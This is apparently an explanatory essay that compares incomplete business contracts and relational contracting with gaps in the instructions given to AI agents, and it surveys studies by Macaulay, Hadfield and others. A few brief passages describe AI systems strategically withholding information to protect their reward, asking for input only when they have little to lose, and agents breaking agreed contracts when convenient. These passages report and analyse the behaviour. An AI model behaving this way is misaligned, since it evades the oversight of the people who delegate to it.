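# Relational contracts, clarifying questions and ongoing oversight as substitutes for complete AI instructions

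## Why instructions have gaps, and how gaps can be filled later

An incomplete contract is an agreement that is silent or ambiguous about some of the situations that may arise while it runs. Economists and legal scholars have studied such agreements for more than seventy years, mostly in dealings between firms or between employers and workers. The same problem appears when a person gives a task to an AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions toward a goal the person has set, because no instruction covers every case. In both settings, the party who delegates is the *principal*, and the person or system that carries out the task is the *agent*. Long-term trading partners often leave terms open and settle matters by talking when something comes up. An AI agent might fill gaps in a similar way by asking questions, handing ambiguous cases to someone with authority, or working under repeated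 review, though this would take time and effort from the people it asks.

Suppose someone pays a worker a fixed sum for each box carried across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot that learned the job in an empty room and is rewarded only for the number of boxes it moves goes straight through the vase.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare the robot from a 2016 AI safety paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with a human worker who has the same written terms. They argue that the worker's contract also contains implied terms. The worker expects to pay for the breakage, lose the job, get a bad name with other employers, or just feel ashamed. The robot has only its reward function, the formula that assigns a score to each action in each situation.

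Adding a rule about vases would not help much, because the rule would need exceptions, and those exceptions would need exceptions of their own. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need within the hour, breaking the vase doesn't matter, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

### Why nobody writes the complete version

The box contract falls short of the ideal of a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent must do, and what the principal must pay, in every possible situation. Even contracts that look complete usually aren't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means the promise to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the payment to be due if the peas arrive rotten, but the contract doesn't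 mention either case.

They collected the reasons that economists and lawyers give for such gaps and paired each with a counterpart from AI design. The table is based on their list and uses the box-carrying job as an example.

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Nobody thought of a vase | Side effects that the designer never considered |
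| Cost of thinking and drafting | Terms for every obstacle would take longer to write than the job takes to do | Designers stop short of coding every contingency |
| Facts that no enforcer can check | A court cannot tell whether the worker took care | Rewards that no known method can make a system learn |
| Planned renegotiation | The parties expect to revise the terms once they know more | Designers expect to revise the reward |
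| Planned completion by a third party | A court or arbitrator will supply the term if a dispute arises | Someone other than the designer will supply the missing part |
| Strategic silence | A party keeps quiet about a case because raising it would reveal something | Designers withhold information from a learning system on purpose; a more advanced system might withhold information to protect its current reward |

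The parallel is close in the first two rows. It is weakest in the last, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede, because designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward. It is also weak in the third row, because a court that cannot verify a fact faces a different obstacle from an engineer who cannot get a system to learn a goal, even if the result in both cases is a missing term.

The economist Tirole pointed out that mainstream contract theory assumes thinking about contingencies takes no effort, which leaves no reason for a contract ever to be too long. Accounting for that effort explains many short contracts, though perhaps not all of them. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, in *More Is Less* (2024), note that many contracts have no clause about breach, even though breach is neither rare nor hard to describe. Few contracts had a pandemic clause in 2020, which may have been reasonable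 beforehand, but they knew of no evidence that parties rushed to add one afterwards. They also find strategic silence an unsatisfying explanation. A seller who proposes a low penalty for breach may reveal that breach is likely, but they argue that this should distort the clause and would not normally eliminate it.

For present AI systems there are two sets of gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote about reward functions, which developers fix during training. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, carried the idea over to large language models. Developers commonly train these models by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. They then fit a reward $r$ so that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

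$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the comparisons that people made constrain the reward $r$. Everywhere else the reward is an extrapolation, and a model can learn, for instance, that long answers score well whether or not they help. The user then adds a prompt, which Stanczak and colleagues treat as a contract that the user proposes on the spot. Questions and review during a task can fill gaps in the prompt, but they do much less to correct a reward that went wrong in training, except where a person catches the resulting behaviour.

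### When a gap is better than a clause

The parties leave some gaps on purpose. Whether the vase matters depends on what is in the boxes and how late it is. The principal will know both on the day, but would have to guess when writing a term a month earlier. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a trade-off between specifying behaviour beforehand, with poor information, and afterwards, with better information.

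Employment is the oldest formally modelled case of leaving details to be decided later. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) contrasted a sales contract, in which the seller promises a particular thing, with an employment contract, in which the worker accepts the employer's authority to choose the task later, within limits. He derived the conditions under which rational parties prefer the employment contract and the limits they would put on the employer's authority. An instruction to an AI agent looks much more like an employment contract than a sales contract. "Tidy up my inbox", for example, gives the agent authority within vague limits.

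In *Satisficing Contracts*, Bolton (2009) summarised a model he built with Antoine Faure-Grimaud, in which thinking takes time and delay makes the partners worse off. Two partners can then do better by signing early, leaving some cases open, and agreeing on who will decide them. This right to decide, called a *control right*, is valuable because its holder can put off hard thinking until it proves necessary. The more cautious partner tends to get it, because having the final decision makes that partner willing to sign quickly. In the model, partners whose aims conflict write more complete contracts, partly because each fears how the other would use discretion and partly because each becomes less willing to share honestly what they know. This suggests that someone instructing an AI agent should leave things open to the extent that the agent's aims match their own, and write down the rest.

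Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart have a different argument, that a clause about one event can do harm by giving the parties more to quarrel over when they renegotiate after another. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a basic product, and the buyer later needs an add-on that costs the seller 40 and is worth 50 to the buyer. Both regard an even split of the gain as fair, so with no clause about add-ons they agree on a price of 45. Now suppose the contract also had a clause for some other event, in which the add-on costs either 6 or 12, is worth 4 more than it costs, and always sells for 11. (The 12 and the 11 fill in values that their example leaves open.) The seller can point to the cheap version, where the seller's margin is 5, and argue that a fair price now is 40 plus 5, plus half of the additional gain of 6, or 48. The buyer can point to the expensive version, where the seller loses 1, and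 by the same reasoning get 42. Whoever feels short-changed then does only what the contract strictly requires. The result reverses when the parties already disagree strongly about what is fair, since they would quarrel with or without the clause.

Most of this does not transfer to software, which has no share of the gains to haggle over. The part that does transfer is that a clause about one case changes how people read similar cases. If a user tells an agent to ask before deleting anything in folder A, the agent could infer that folder B also needs permission because it is similar, or that it doesn't because the user mentioned only A. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart suggest that this is why acquisition contracts often excuse the buyer after a "material adverse change" without listing the changes. The equivalent instruction for an agent is "Ask before doing anything hard to undo", which leaves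 the agent to work out what counts.

### Two meanings of "relational contract"

Economists and lawyers both use the term *relational contract* for agreements that work despite their gaps, but they mean different things by it.

In economics, a relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value future dealings. It is *self-enforcing* because a side that broke it would lose more in future business than it would gain now. Legal scholars use the term more broadly. They also include informal sanctions such as guilt and shame, but they focus mainly on where duties come from. Starting with Stewart Macaulay, who interviewed businesspeople in the early 1960s, and Ian Macneil, who wrote in the 1970s, they have held that custom and the relationship itself add obligations that the contract's text does not contain. The worker who walks round the vase fits both descriptions,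 because she would like to be hired again and also knows that people who carry boxes are not supposed to break things.

The distinction matters for AI because relational contracts in the economic sense work only if the agent has something to lose. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting the resources that AI agents use, notes that language-model agents usually exist for one task and then disappear, which leaves no agent to sanction. The legal sense requires only an agent that can work out what the relationship and the surrounding customs imply.

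There is now some evidence that language models can predict how the parties to a contract would have filled a gap in it. Courts may fill such gaps with default rules, which CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?*, part of a law-school casebook, compares to the default font size in a word processor. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested whether the rest of the contract reveals what the parties would have written. They hid a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation that would trigger it, and had readers predict the term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers reached 59% and language models 88%. The models also did well when the researchers repeated the exercise on more than a hundred other contracts.

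So an agent can fill many gaps without asking anyone. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals look, and only a third from the particular text. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. Their accuracy fell to around 60% when the parties had chosen something unusual, though this was still better than any human group. An agent that guesses well on average will therefore make its mistakes with principals who want something unusual, and a question would be most useful in those cases. The experiment could only test guesses about terms that had been drafted and then hidden, so Arbel and Hoffman are inferring that the results extend to terms nobody ever drafted.

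### Asking, escalating and working under review

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its content and the available context do not single out one intended sequence of actions. Context can resolve ambiguous wording, so the same sentence may be clear in one setting and underspecified in another. When a request is underspecified, the agent should seek clarification or hold off rather than guess.

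An AI agent has three ways to get a missing term from a person. It can ask the user a *clarifying question* before or during the task, such as whether it may move a vase while moving boxes. *Escalation* passes the decision to someone with the authority to make it, who may not be the user. If the vase belongs to the landlord, for example, the user cannot decide. Under *ongoing oversight*, a person checks the work repeatedly, can approve, interrupt or correct it, and may notice the vase when the agent has not. All three resemble *renegotiation*, in which firms change agreed terms by mutual consent once they learn new facts. Renegotiation between firms carries the risk of *hold-up*, where one side exploits its partner's existing investment to demand better terms. An AI agent that simply accepts the principal's answer cannot do this, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the possibility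 that a much more strategic system would have to be "bought out" of its original goal.

Any of these remedies can replace a written term only if someone notices the gap, the right person can resolve it, the agent follows the answer, and the whole process takes less effort than writing the term in advance.

Someone has to notice a gap before it can be filled, a step that is easy to overlook because most discussions start with the gap already identified. Arbel and Hoffman's readers did not have to find the gap, because the researchers gave them the scenario that the missing clause governed. The box robot would never ask about the vase, because nothing in its reward gives it a reason to. The problem is harder when a system detects a gap and doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that a badly aligned system loses more from human intervention than a well aligned one does, so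 willingness to seek input might be a signal of good alignment. They add that counting questions would not be enough. A system could ask freely when it has little to lose and proceed without asking when it has a lot to lose.

The person who receives the question needs both the right to decide and the knowledge to decide well. In a 1997 model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole call the right *formal authority* and the practical capacity *real authority*. A user who clicks "approve" on a database change that she cannot read has formal authority but not real authority, so the agent has in effect made the decision.

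In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts with each other and then carried them out. They tended to leave out contingencies, and they broke the contracts when that was convenient. These agents were trading for their own side's gain, so their situation was quite different from that of an assistant whose user has just answered its question. Still, an agent's agreement to a term is weak evidence that it will keep to it.

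That leaves cost. A written term costs the same whether or not its case ever comes up, while a question costs something only when it does. Let $d$ be the time it takes to think a case through and write it down, $\pi$ the chance that the case arises in one run of the task, $q$ the time it takes a person to answer a question about it, $n$ the probability that the agent notices, and $h$ the time lost when it doesn't. Over $R$ runs, and assuming that the written term and the answer both work perfectly, leaving the case open is cheaper if

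$$R\,\pi\,[\,nq + (1-n)h\,] < d$$

Suppose a task has 40 odd cases, each with a 2% chance of arising per run. Writing an instruction for one case takes three minutes, and answering a question about it takes five. Writing instructions for all 40 takes two hours. If the principal writes none of them and the agent notices every gap, the principal spends an average of four minutes per run answering questions, so writing everything down saves time only after 30 runs. If the agent misses half the gaps and each miss takes two hours to repair, the average rises to 50 minutes per run, and writing everything down saves time by the third run. Needless questions would raise the average further. An agent that stores each answer and reuses it would lower the average, because the principal would answer a question about each case at most once, and only for cases that occur.

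## Field studies: how firms settle what their contracts leave open

Much of what scholars know about how firms choose between writing a term into the contract and settling the matter later goes back to one small study by the law professor Stewart Macaulay.

### The Wisconsin interviews

In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) reported on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. The interviews ranged from 30 minutes with a busy, dismissive sales manager to six hours with a large corporation's general counsel. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 of them made machinery.

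He used "contract" to mean planning for as many contingencies as the parties can foresee, together with the use or threat of legal sanctions, rather than a signed piece of paper. A deal can have a lot of planning and little use of sanctions, or the reverse. General Motors might negotiate a ten-year aluminium supply agreement in great detail and never look at it again, while a home-owner's casual arrangement with an estate agent might end in a lawsuit.

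Most deals are partly planned. Macaulay's example is a taxi company that orders ten Studebaker cars.

| What the parties could plan | What they did |
|---|---|
| What each side has to do | Agreed explicitly on the cars, the date and the price |
| What happens if circumstances change | Both assumed, without mentioning it, that the buyer could cancel if the taxi business fell off |
| What happens if a car is defective | The seller assumed it would only have to repair or replace the car; the buyer assumed it would also get its lost profits |
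| Whether a court would enforce the deal | Neither thought about it |

Neither side knew about the mismatch over defective cars, so neither would have thought to ask. A user who tells an AI agent to "clean up" a folder may have the same problem if the agent is confident this means deleting duplicates.

Many firms did plan on paper. About 1,200 manufacturers answered a request for their business forms, and 850 of them used standard printed terms, typically in small type on the back. But the buyer and the seller each had a form, and ten of the 12 purchasing agents whom Macaulay interviewed said that the terms frequently differed. A clerk in the buyer's office, who had 100 to 500 forms to check each day, would compare the goods and the price on the front of the two forms and file them together, even if the terms on the back contradicted each other.

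One large packaging manufacturer audited its records to see how many orders had no agreed terms and conditions or no binding contract at all. Such orders put it at risk of a loss because it printed each customer's design on the packaging and could not salvage the material afterwards. In a sample of five days of orders from each year, the share was 75.0% in 1953, 69.4% in 1954, 71.5% in 1955 and 59.5% in 1956. Buyers and sellers almost always agreed on the goods and the price, so the gaps were in the other terms. The audit covered only how orders began, not how many later went wrong.

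### What happened in the gaps

Cancelled orders best show how firms handled a change of circumstances. Legally, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus its expected profit. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. A lawyer with large industrial clients recalled that his clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach, because they didn't think of it as wrong.

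Here trade custom displaced the term that the law would have supplied. Arbel and Hoffman's language models filled gaps by predicting what a contract would have contained. An agent that does the same could predict the written term correctly and still misjudge what the parties would do.

In disputes too, the parties often negotiated as though their contract did not exist, even when it was detailed and covered late delivery. One purchasing agent said, "you get the other man on the telephone and deal with the problem." Two companies' in-house lawyers kept their letterhead off the correspondence until there was no hope of a peaceful settlement. Only five of the 12 purchasing agents had ever been in a contract dispute where both sides had lawyers, and none of them had been through a trial.

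Court records were consistent with this. Private contract cases made up 2,779 of the 58,293 civil actions filed in the United States District Courts in fiscal year 1961, or just under 5%. This figure doesn't show how often contract disputes led to lawsuits, because nobody knew how many disputes there had been.

### Why it worked, and when firms planned anyway

Macaulay attributed the success of these informal dealings partly to circumstances that had nothing to do with goodwill. Each side's main obligation was clear because the product was either standard or specified by experienced professionals, who knew the customs of the trade well enough to fill the remaining gaps. Buyers could test most products, so there was little room for honest disagreement about quality. A default was also unlikely to be disastrous, because buyers could order the same part from two suppliers, sellers kept reserves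 for bad debts, and either side could insure against many of the risks.

Personal ties helped too. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have known each other for five to 25 years. The salesman brought gossip about shortages and price increases, and because he had to face the customer when a delivery was late, he put pressure on his own production staff. Firms also hoped for repeat orders. Some industrial buyers sent "report cards" on their suppliers to the suppliers' top management. A firm that treated its partners badly could also expect other firms to hear about it.

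Some work people give AI agents resembles these transactions. A user can run a program and check whether its output is right, much as a buyer can measure a machined part. A wedding speech is different, because the user and the agent could discuss it at length and still disagree about what would be good.

Detailed planning had drawbacks. If one side insisted on settling what should happen in some unlikely event, the exchange of letters could delay or lose the sale. Some businessmen complained that under a carefully planned deal the other side did only what the contract required, much as Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's model would predict. According to Macaulay, they were more worried about being held to the letter of the contract themselves. But he thought firms left some gaps without considering them, either because they didn't appreciate the risk or because they followed habits they had set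 years earlier and never reconsidered.

The same businesses could plan exhaustively when they thought it worthwhile. The contract for a $65 million sale of the Empire State Building ran to 400 pages, and the 34 parties involved had over 100 lawyers working on it. Firms were more likely to plan when the work was long and complex, or when a failure could do great harm. A manufacturer selling air conditioners to motels in the South might insist on a clause limiting its liability, because a breakdown in summer could cost a motel a lot of business.

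Firms planned partly for internal reasons. The production manager had not taken part in the negotiations, so he relied on a detailed contract to know what to make and what to do if something obvious went wrong. A sales manager might also put a point in writing so that his own salesmen could not concede it later. Both reasons apply when one AI agent passes part of a job to another. The second agent wasn't there for the conversation with the user, so it won't know what was settled unless someone writes it down.

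Attitudes also depended on a person's job. Sales departments disliked contracts, which they saw as one more hurdle before a sale, while financial controllers liked them because they defined and limited the firm's risks. Firms did go to court when they had no relationship left to protect. Perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appellate courts was a dealer's suit against a manufacturer that had terminated the dealer's franchise. The dealer had often lost a great deal of money and could expect no more business from the manufacturer.

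### Braham's objection

Macaulay warned that "the likelihood of error because of sampling bias may be considerable." His sample had no makers of food products, textiles, scientific instruments or petroleum products. But he looked as hard for cases where firms did not use contracts as for cases where they did.

The way he found his interviewees adds to the concern. In an email published in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, he recalled that his father-in-law, the retired general manager of S.C. Johnson, arranged for him to talk with friends who ran big companies. So at least some of his interviewees belonged to a circle of executives who knew each other, where personal ties probably matter more than in business generally.

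Braham (2000), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business Re-examined*, reviewed the claim that business is mainly non-contractual, which a large literature had traced to Macaulay. He thought Macaulay's 1963 paper "so methodologically flawed that it should be treated with extreme care." He wanted a count of how many disputes firms resolve through contract law and how many they resolve without it. He also accused Macaulay of contradicting himself by asserting that contract law plays no role in business and later finding that its role had grown.

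Macaulay (2017), in *A New Legal Realism*, replied that he would be delighted to see such a count but could not imagine how anyone would produce it. Researchers would have to decide whether two firms have used contract law when they quote clauses at each other but nobody mentions suing. Even if they agreed, most firms don't keep the records needed, and those that do may not share them. A car company's lawyer once had the figures on its lawsuits in front of him and refused to reveal any of them. As for the contradiction, Macaulay denied ever claiming that contract law plays no role. He had claimed that it is sometimes useful, sometimes an implied threat and sometimes almost irrelevant, and that academics tend to overestimate it.

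Macaulay is right about the contradiction. His 1963 paper describes firms that threatened to sue, and others that used the terms of an agreement to block an unreasonable demand. His answer about counting is weaker, because the difficulty of getting a number explains why he didn't have one but doesn't make "often" and "frequently" more precise. Interviews can show that a practice exists and how the people involved explain it. They are much worse at showing how common it is, or whether firms that settle by telephone do better than firms that don't.

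Macaulay also appealed to later studies that reached roughly the same conclusions in many countries. In *Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract* (1977), he had already collected similar findings from Britain, Japan, Korea, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Poland. The Polish case is perhaps the most interesting, because managers of socialist enterprises avoided litigation even though they were formally expected to enforce their contracts, partly so that planners would hear about problems. These studies make it unlikely that Macaulay's findings were peculiar to Wisconsin. But as he conceded, the later studies he cited also rest largely on informants' opinions, the weakness Braham complained about.

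Macaulay also observed in the 1977 article that large organisations seldom need legal rights against weaker parties because they get what they want by command, so not every informal settlement should be taken for cooperation. A small supplier that lets a big customer cancel an order may be showing flexibility or may have no choice, and a researcher who interviews the customer's purchasing agent won't necessarily learn which.

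### Contracts that firms consult but don't enforce

Hadfield and Bozovic (2016), in *Scaffolding*, put similar questions to 30 California businesses about fifty years after Macaulay's study. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, later co-wrote the comparison between contracts and reward functions. Each interviewee described one important outside relationship and, where possible, a recent dispute. For the 18 firms that considered themselves innovative, the relationship was one that mattered for innovation, and for the other 12, all small, it was with a customer or supplier.

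Those 12 sounded much like Macaulay's manufacturers. A clothing manufacturer's order forms gave customers no right to cancel, but in practice a customer could cancel if production had barely begun. If production was further along, the customer might take the half-finished clothes at a discount. If retailers refused a finished order, the manufacturer and its customer would restyle the clothes and sell them elsewhere or split the loss.

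The customs were specific to each trade. A customer who ordered the wrong shopping bags had to accept them. But if a customer made a mistake in a clothing order and the manufacturer had failed to double-check, the manufacturer bore the whole loss. In effect, the clothing trade required manufacturers to ask a clarifying question and penalized them if they didn't. Even these two fairly similar kinds of manufacturing had different rules about when a supplier should query an order. Users of AI agents have had little time to develop such customs, and an agent that picked up its habits from one kind of work could easily misjudge another.

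Like the other 12, the innovative firms regarded lawsuits as too slow and expensive to be a realistic threat. They relied on reputation and on the possibility of ending the relationship. Yet many of them worked hard on written agreements, consulted lawyers, added to the documents as the work changed, and went back to them when there was a problem. An executive at a consumer electronics company said that neither side intended to use its contract, but also said, "I cite contracts all the time."

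Hadfield and Bozovic think this is because these firms had no trade custom to rely on. One interviewee described a contract that barred a company from using its partner's technology to improve its own, which left unclear whether fixing a bug was an improvement. Similarly, suppose a supplier delivers a device that is twice as fast as expected but uses three times as much power. Nobody in the trade has seen this case before, so nobody can say whether it is a breach.

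If the partners have no shared way to decide what counts as a breach, the threat to end the relationship doesn't work well either, because one side may punish conduct that the other honestly thought acceptable. Hadfield and Bozovic argue that a formal contract, read with the help of lawyers who reason in a standard way, gives both sides a similar idea of what a breach is, a kind of support they call *scaffolding*. The partners then punish a breach informally, by leaving or damaging the offender's reputation. This separates defining a breach from punishing one, which most accounts of contracts had treated as a single job for the courts.

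Some of the documents were unlikely to be legally enforceable. One interviewee knew that lawyers considered memoranda of understanding legally worthless, but used them anyway because they made it clear what the two sides had discussed. Another said that when something came up that nobody had thought of, the partners would go back to what they had agreed, work out what seemed fair in that light, and add the answer as an attachment. An AI agent and its user could use a written brief in much the same way, consulting it to help settle new questions and adding each answer to it.

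Besides taking time, asking another firm a question can reveal that the asker is thinking of leaving, or give away a commercial secret. One respondent in the interviews said that firms seldom discussed the contract with the other party after rereading it, because they would not want the other party to know that they were reviewing their obligations. This usually isn't a problem when an AI assistant asks its own user a question, but it is when an agent negotiates with another company for the user, because the agent's questions may reveal the user's plans.

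These results have several limitations. The firms classified themselves, and the researchers recruited some of them through personal contacts. Because all 12 non-innovative firms were small, some of the difference between the groups may come from size, although the innovative group included a firm with only ten employees. The researchers did not collect the contracts, and they make no claim about how common the practice is.

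Courts may also matter more than the interviews suggest. Hadfield and Bozovic accept that some terms, such as a formula for sharing revenue, can be worth enforcing even in these relationships. *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* reports that parties in highly innovative markets rely heavily on the formal legal system, and use formal contracts more as they become better connected. The proposed reason is that the contacts who pass on news of a firm's bad behaviour can also pass on its technical secrets. If that's right, some of the innovative firms' paperwork was there to give them legal protection.

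### Do relationships replace written terms?

Economists and management scholars have asked whether formal contracts and relationships are substitutes or complements. They are *substitutes* if a better relationship makes a formal contract less valuable, and *complements* if it makes the contract more valuable. Macaulay's evidence from manufacturers suggests they are substitutes, while Hadfield and Bozovic's evidence from innovative firms suggests they are complements.

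Working together repeatedly could either increase or reduce firms' use of formal contracts. Corts and Singh (2004), in *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice*, point out that it reduces incentive problems, which leaves less for a formal contract to do, but can also make contracts cheaper to write, for example because the partners have learned what tends to go wrong. The net result depends on which effect is larger.

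They looked at offshore drilling, where the form of payment gives a fairly clean measure. Osmundsen, Rosendahl and Skjerpen (2012) describe how an oil or gas company designs the well, writes the drilling procedures and then hires a rig, usually for one well at a time, from owners who bid for the work. In the Gulf of Mexico, the company mostly pays by the day. The alternative is a fixed price for the job, which gives the driller a strong incentive to finish quickly because any time it saves lowers its costs. Economists call such a contract *high-powered*.

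Corts and Singh found that oil and gas companies were less likely to choose a fixed-price contract as they dealt with a driller more often. They concluded that repeated dealing and high-powered contracts are substitutes in this industry.

Companies do not choose drillers at random, which makes the effect of familiarity hard to isolate. Suppose an oil company gives its most unpredictable wells to drillers it knows well, and also prefers day rates for unpredictable wells. Familiar drillers would then get more day-rate contracts even if familiarity had no effect on the choice of contract. Corts and Singh addressed this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on finding a factor that affects which firms work together but does not otherwise affect how they choose to pay. The results depend on that assumption, which the data cannot fully test.

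Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, concluded that the two are complements. They used survey data on information services that one firm supplied to another, and defined *relational governance* as trust together with habits such as sharing information and working collaboratively. Managers who used more customised contracts also tended to use more relational governance, and the combination was associated with better performance. Poppo and Zenger reasoned that a contract makes expectations explicit, while trust and cooperation deal with whatever the contract leaves out.

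A survey can cover enough relationships to show how their features are related, which a few dozen interviews can't do reliably. But it relies on managers' descriptions of their own dealings, and a manager who is happy with a supplier may describe both the contract and the relationship generously. It can also be hard to tell whether the contract helped build trust or whether firms that already trusted each other found it easier to write a detailed one.

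The two findings conflict less than they seem, because "formal contract" means something different in each. Corts and Singh looked at how strongly the payment rewarded the driller for finishing cheaply, while Poppo and Zenger looked at how far the parties had tailored the contract to their dealings. A day-rate contract can still come with long, detailed drilling procedures. So a good relationship might reduce the need for strong financial incentives while making a clear description of the work more useful. This fits Macaulay's separation of planning from sanctions. It also fits a later study, quoted in Macaulay's reply to Braham, in which Rosalinde Klein Woolthuis and colleagues argued that trust and contracts can be complements because firms often don't use contracts in a strictly legal way.

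Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009) describe a similar mixture in *Contracting for Innovation*. In their account, firms that develop something new together "braid" explicit and implicit terms so they can keep adjusting the work. They neither specify everything in advance nor rely entirely on unwritten norms.

The box-carrying robot is in effect on a high-powered contract, because it is rewarded only for the boxes it carries. A driller who is paid a day rate and follows the oil company's procedures is closer to an AI agent whose user reviews its work. This comparison suggests that regular questions and review could let a user rely less on a crude measure of output, though the user would still need to write a clear brief. None of these studies tested this with software, and the drilling result comes from a single industry.

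### When a relationship comes under strain

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary trading, when keeping a promise may not cost very much. Macaulay noted that firms build up goodwill partly for harder times. Sellers were rationing goods after the Second World War, and a buyer that might face such a shortage needed goodwill with its suppliers. A shortage that the firms did not cause makes it easier to measure what goodwill is worth.

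Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria studied the Kenyan rose trade in *The Value of Relationships* (2015). Kenyan exporters can sell roses at auction in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers, but they can't count on a court to enforce the direct deals. After the disputed presidential election of December 2007, violence disrupted some of the flower-growing regions and had little effect on others. Exporters in the affected regions were short of workers and struggled to meet their commitments.

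Macchiavello and Morjaria first used ordinary trading to estimate what a relationship was worth. Suppose an exporter has promised a regular buyer 1,000 roses, and the auction price rises to 20 cents a stem above the agreed price. If the exporter still delivers, it gives up $200, so keeping the relationship must be worth at least that much. They found that this minimum value was higher in older relationships.

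During the violence, exporters delivered most reliably in relationships of intermediate age, and less reliably in both the newest and the oldest ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by reputation. A new relationship was not yet worth much to the exporter. In a very old one, the buyer had already made up its mind about the exporter, so one bad month would not change its opinion much. In a relationship of intermediate age, the exporter had something valuable to lose and still had to prove that it was reliable.

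A shock like this can show what firms do when keeping a promise becomes expensive, whereas interviews and surveys mostly rely on firms' own accounts. The pattern also suggests that a long record of good service is an imperfect guide to how a supplier will behave under strain, at least when the supplier knows that its record is secure. But the violence did not determine which exporters had old buyers and which had new ones, and the oldest buyers may have differed in other ways, such as in how easily they could get roses elsewhere. Shipment records also contain only deliveries, so they do not show what exporters and buyers said to each other when roses ran short.

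## Economic theory: when a relationship can replace written terms, and whether an AI agent qualifies

The Kenyan exporter that gave up $200 to keep its word was weighing one gain now against a series of smaller gains later. Economists express that comparison as a condition for how much temptation to break a promise a relationship can withstand. The condition applies to any two parties who expect to deal with each other again and who each have something to lose if the dealings stop, but it is much less clear that an AI agent has anything to lose.

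### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose two firms deal with each other every month and no court will enforce their promises. A firm that keeps its word earns $C$ each month. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount $D$ that month, but its partner then stops cooperating, and the cheating firm earns only $P$ in every later month. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm gives to next month's money compared with this month's. The weight is below 1 because the firm prefers money sooner and because the dealings might end for an unrelated reason.

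Keeping its word for good is worth $C + \delta C + \delta^2 C + \dots$, which adds up to $C/(1-\delta)$. Cheating is worth $D + \delta P/(1-\delta)$. The firm therefore does at least as well by keeping its word when

$$D - C \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(C - P)$$

The left side is the gain from cheating once. On the right, $C - P$ is the relationship's monthly value, which is what the firm earns with its partner's cooperation minus what it would earn without it. An agreement is self-enforcing when the condition holds for both parties.

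If a relationship is worth 10 a month and $\delta = 0.9$, the fraction $\delta/(1-\delta)$ equals 9, so the firm resists any temptation up to 90. At $\delta = 0.5$ the fraction equals 1, so the firm resists temptations only up to 10. If $\delta$ reflects only the chance of another month, the fraction is also the number of further months the firm can expect, which is nine in the first case and one in the second.

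Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, write the same condition with an interest rate $r$, so that $1/r$ replaces $\delta/(1-\delta)$. They illustrate it with a game from the economist David Kreps. Player 1 decides whether to trust player 2, and if she doesn't, both get nothing. If she does, player 2 can honour that trust, which gives each of them 1, or betray it, which gives him 2 and her −1. In a single round he would betray her, so she should not trust him. Over many rounds, he gains 1 once by betraying her but loses 1 in every later round, so trust can last if $\delta$ is at least 0.5. Patience doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because a pair who never trust each other also have no reason to change.

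Gibbons and Henderson prefer to call this "assurance" rather than trust, because player 1 relies on player 2's incentives and doesn't need to think well of him.

There is also field evidence that firms and governments behave roughly as the condition predicts. In Vietnam in the mid-1990s, suppliers gave buyers more time to pay when there were few similar suppliers nearby. A buyer who defaulted there would have struggled to find another supplier, which lowers $P$. Between 1960 and 2006, governments in 42 countries nationalised foreign-owned oil assets 98 times. They were more likely to do so when oil prices were high, which raises $D$, and when political institutions were weak, so that they lost less by breaking the deal.

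When the temptation to break an agreement varies from month to month, partners can cooperate fully in ordinary months and attempt something less ambitious when the temptation is high. Someone who lets an AI agent reorganise files freely but approves each payment herself is making a similar adjustment.

### What the parties can fall back on

The basic condition takes $P$, the earnings after a breakdown, as given. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, worked out where those earnings come from and how they depend on who owns what.

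In their model, a supplier uses an asset, such as a machine, to make a product for a buyer. Both can see how good the product is, but neither can prove it to a court, so the buyer can only promise to pay more for good work. If the buyer owns the machine, the supplier is in effect an employee, and the buyer owns the product. If the supplier owns the machine, the supplier is a contractor and owns the product until the buyer pays.

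Suppose good work makes the product worth 100 to the buyer, poor work makes it worth 60, and anyone else would pay 20 for it. The buyer wants to pay 40 more for good work than for poor work. If the buyer employs the worker, it can promise a bonus of 40 for good work, but it would gain 40 by refusing to pay because it already has the product.

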